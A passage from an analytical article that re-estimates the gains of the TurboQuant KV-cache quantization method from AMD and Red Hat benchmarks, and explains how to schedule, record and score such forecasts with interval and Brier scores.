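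Using 4 bits instead of 8 raised total throughput 1.63x, from 17,536 to 28,539 tokens a second. The typical wait for a first token fell from 13.9 seconds to 0.89. AMD calls this 17.1x faster, but its reported times give 15.6x. A conversation's history was still in the cache 67.7% of the time with 4 bits, compared with 5.3% with 8.

A twofold difference in room can change the hit rate this much because of how a full cache behaves. Suppose the memory holds 20 conversations at 8 bits and 40 at 4 bits, and 32 conversations take turns. If the system deletes whichever conversation has waited longest, then at 8 bits each one is gone before its next turn, and the chip has to process its whole history again. At 4 bits, all 32 fit. Both formats could hold 15 conversations, and neither could hold 60. The big gain appears only when the number of conversations falls between the two capacities, so AMD's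 1.63x is closer to a peak than an average. AMD also sells the chips, and describes the scenario as one where TurboQuant is especially effective.

Where memory wasn't short, the 8-bit format was still faster. On 8,000-token prompts, AMD's best TurboQuant software reached 88% of the 8-bit format's throughput. On 32,000-token prompts, both were faster than the 16-bit cache, TurboQuant by 15.8% and the 8-bit format by 37.5%, so TurboQuant ran at 84% of the 8-bit speed.

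AMD's results show that part of the slowdown in May came from immature software. Chakrabarti and colleagues found that 4 bits gave quality similar to the 8-bit format on a large model, while 3-bit keys did worse.

### Three estimates

| Date | Cache saving against 16 bits, at equal quality | Throughput of an ordinary service, against an 8-bit cache | Throughput for long agent sessions, against an 8-bit cache |
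| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 March | 2.1x (1.6x to 2.9x) | 1.05x (0.78x to 1.4x) | 1.5x (1.1x to 2.1x) |
| 11 May | 2.4x (2x to 3.4x) | 0.75x (0.65x to 0.95x) | 1.0x (0.6x to 1.6x) |
| December | 3.0x (2.4x to 3.8x) | 0.85x (0.7x to 0.95x) | 1.3x (1.0x to 1.7x) |

The brackets are 80% ranges. In May, the re-test replaces the March estimate in the first two columns. The range in the third column stays wide because Kurtić and colleagues timed prompts of about 1,000 tokens, not long sessions. For December, the cache figure is the geometric mean of Red Hat's 2.4x and AMD's 3.8x, and the ordinary-service figure is based on AMD's 84% to 88%.

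The December estimate for agents uses the shrinkage formula, with the May estimate as the prior. Its middle is 1.0x, or zero in logarithms, and its range implies a standard deviation of 0.38. Allowing a bias of 0.1 for AMD's choice of scenario and an error of 0.25, AMD's result gets 70% of the weight:

0.70 × (0.49 − 0.10) = 0.27, or about 1.3x

A cost forecast should treat the 0.85x result as no gain for an ordinary service, rather than a 15% loss, because an operator who finds the method slower can leave it off.

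It is harder to tell who uses TurboQuant. By May, anyone running vLLM could turn it on with one setting, and in June AMD recommended the 4-bit version for production. Kurtić and colleagues recommended the 8-bit format as the default. We can't tell from either recommendation how many companies followed it. DeepSeek's September model stores its cache in 4 bits, so caches that small do reach users, but other methods can also produce 4-bit caches. A provider can also switch TurboQuant on without telling anyone. Forecasters should therefore keep adoption by the big providers in the forecast as a probability.

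### When to check a claim again

TurboQuant's history suggests a schedule that works for most claims about published methods:

| When | What to look for | What happened with TurboQuant | What to change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Within days | Code that runs and reproduces one of the authors' numbers | The released cache code needed repairs | The error term |
| Within weeks | Independent tests on large models, with a strong baseline | Rivals' re-tests in April, Red Hat's after 48 days, AMD's after 79 | The estimate itself |
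| Within months | Default settings in serving software, and prices compared with competitors' | Red Hat's engineers still preferred 8 bits in May | The chance of adoption |
| Within a year | Rivals' technical reports | Due by March 2027 | The chance of adoption, and the baseline for the next claim |

The dates matter because silence means different things at different times. Suppose a forecaster gives a method a 50% chance of being good, and thinks that a good method has an 80% chance of appearing in a rival's technical report within a year and a bad one 10%. If a year passes with no mention, the chance that it's good falls to 18%:

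0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.18

After three months the figures might be 20% and 5%, and the same silence lowers the chance only to 46%, so a forecaster who gives up on a method at that point is overreacting.

For private methods, prices are usually the first real evidence.

### Recording and scoring the forecast

A forecaster can score an estimate later only if it was specific when they wrote it. An entry for 25 March might read:

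- **Claim:** TurboQuant makes the KV cache at least 6x smaller than a 16-bit cache with no loss of accuracy, on models of about 8 billion parameters.
- **Forecast:** 2.1x at equal quality, with an 80% range of 1.6x to 2.9x.
- **Settled by:** the first independent test on models of at least 30 billion parameters.
- **Check on:** 24 June 2026.
- **Reasons:** the paper's lossless setting is 3.5 bits, the tests are easy and the models small.

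The third line matters most because TurboQuant runs at about 0.66x to 1.63x the speed of the 8-bit format, depending on the test. Someone who picks the test afterwards can therefore make almost any forecast look good.

Based on the Red Hat study, this entry resolves at 2.4x. The log error of the 2.1x forecast is ln(2.4 / 2.1), or about 0.13. Accepting the 6x headline would have given an error of 0.92, and dismissing the claim as worthless (1x) would have given nearly the same error, 0.88.

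Ranges need a different score, or a forecaster could win by always writing "between 0.1x and 100x". The interval score is the width of the range plus a penalty if the result falls outside it. For an 80% range, the penalty is ten times the distance from the result to the nearest end of the range. Width and distance are measured in logarithms, and lower scores are better. The March range for the cache scores 0.6. A believer's range of 4.6x to 6.4x would have scored 6.8, and a cynic's range of 1x to 1.2x would have scored 7.1. The 0.75x result fell just outside the March range for an ordinary service, which scores about 1.

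For yes-or-no forecasts, the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that one of the ten largest AI providers will name TurboQuant in a technical report by March 2027. The score is 0.04 if none does and 0.64 if one does. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 either way.

The result of any one claim is mostly luck, so the whole log is more useful for judging the forecasts. After 20 settled claims, about 16 of the 80% ranges should contain the result, and anything from 13 to 19 is unsurprising. If only 9 do, the ranges are too narrow. The average signed error shows whether the discount is the right size. If realised gains average 0.2 lower in natural logarithms than forecast, or about 18% lower, correcting this means raising the bias term in the shrinkage formula by about 0.56, because the formula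 gives the claim a weight of 0.36.

Forecasters should also check whether their updates tend to go in one direction. A well-judged estimate is as likely to move up as down when new evidence arrives. In the table, the cache estimate rises twice, from 2.1x to 2.4x to 3.0x, which could easily be chance. If most entries in the log rise after the first estimate, the forecaster is discounting too much at the start.

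The log should include claims that nobody re-tests, marked as unsettled rather than failed. Researchers re-test famous methods like TurboQuant within weeks, so a discount learned only from those methods may not suit obscure ones.
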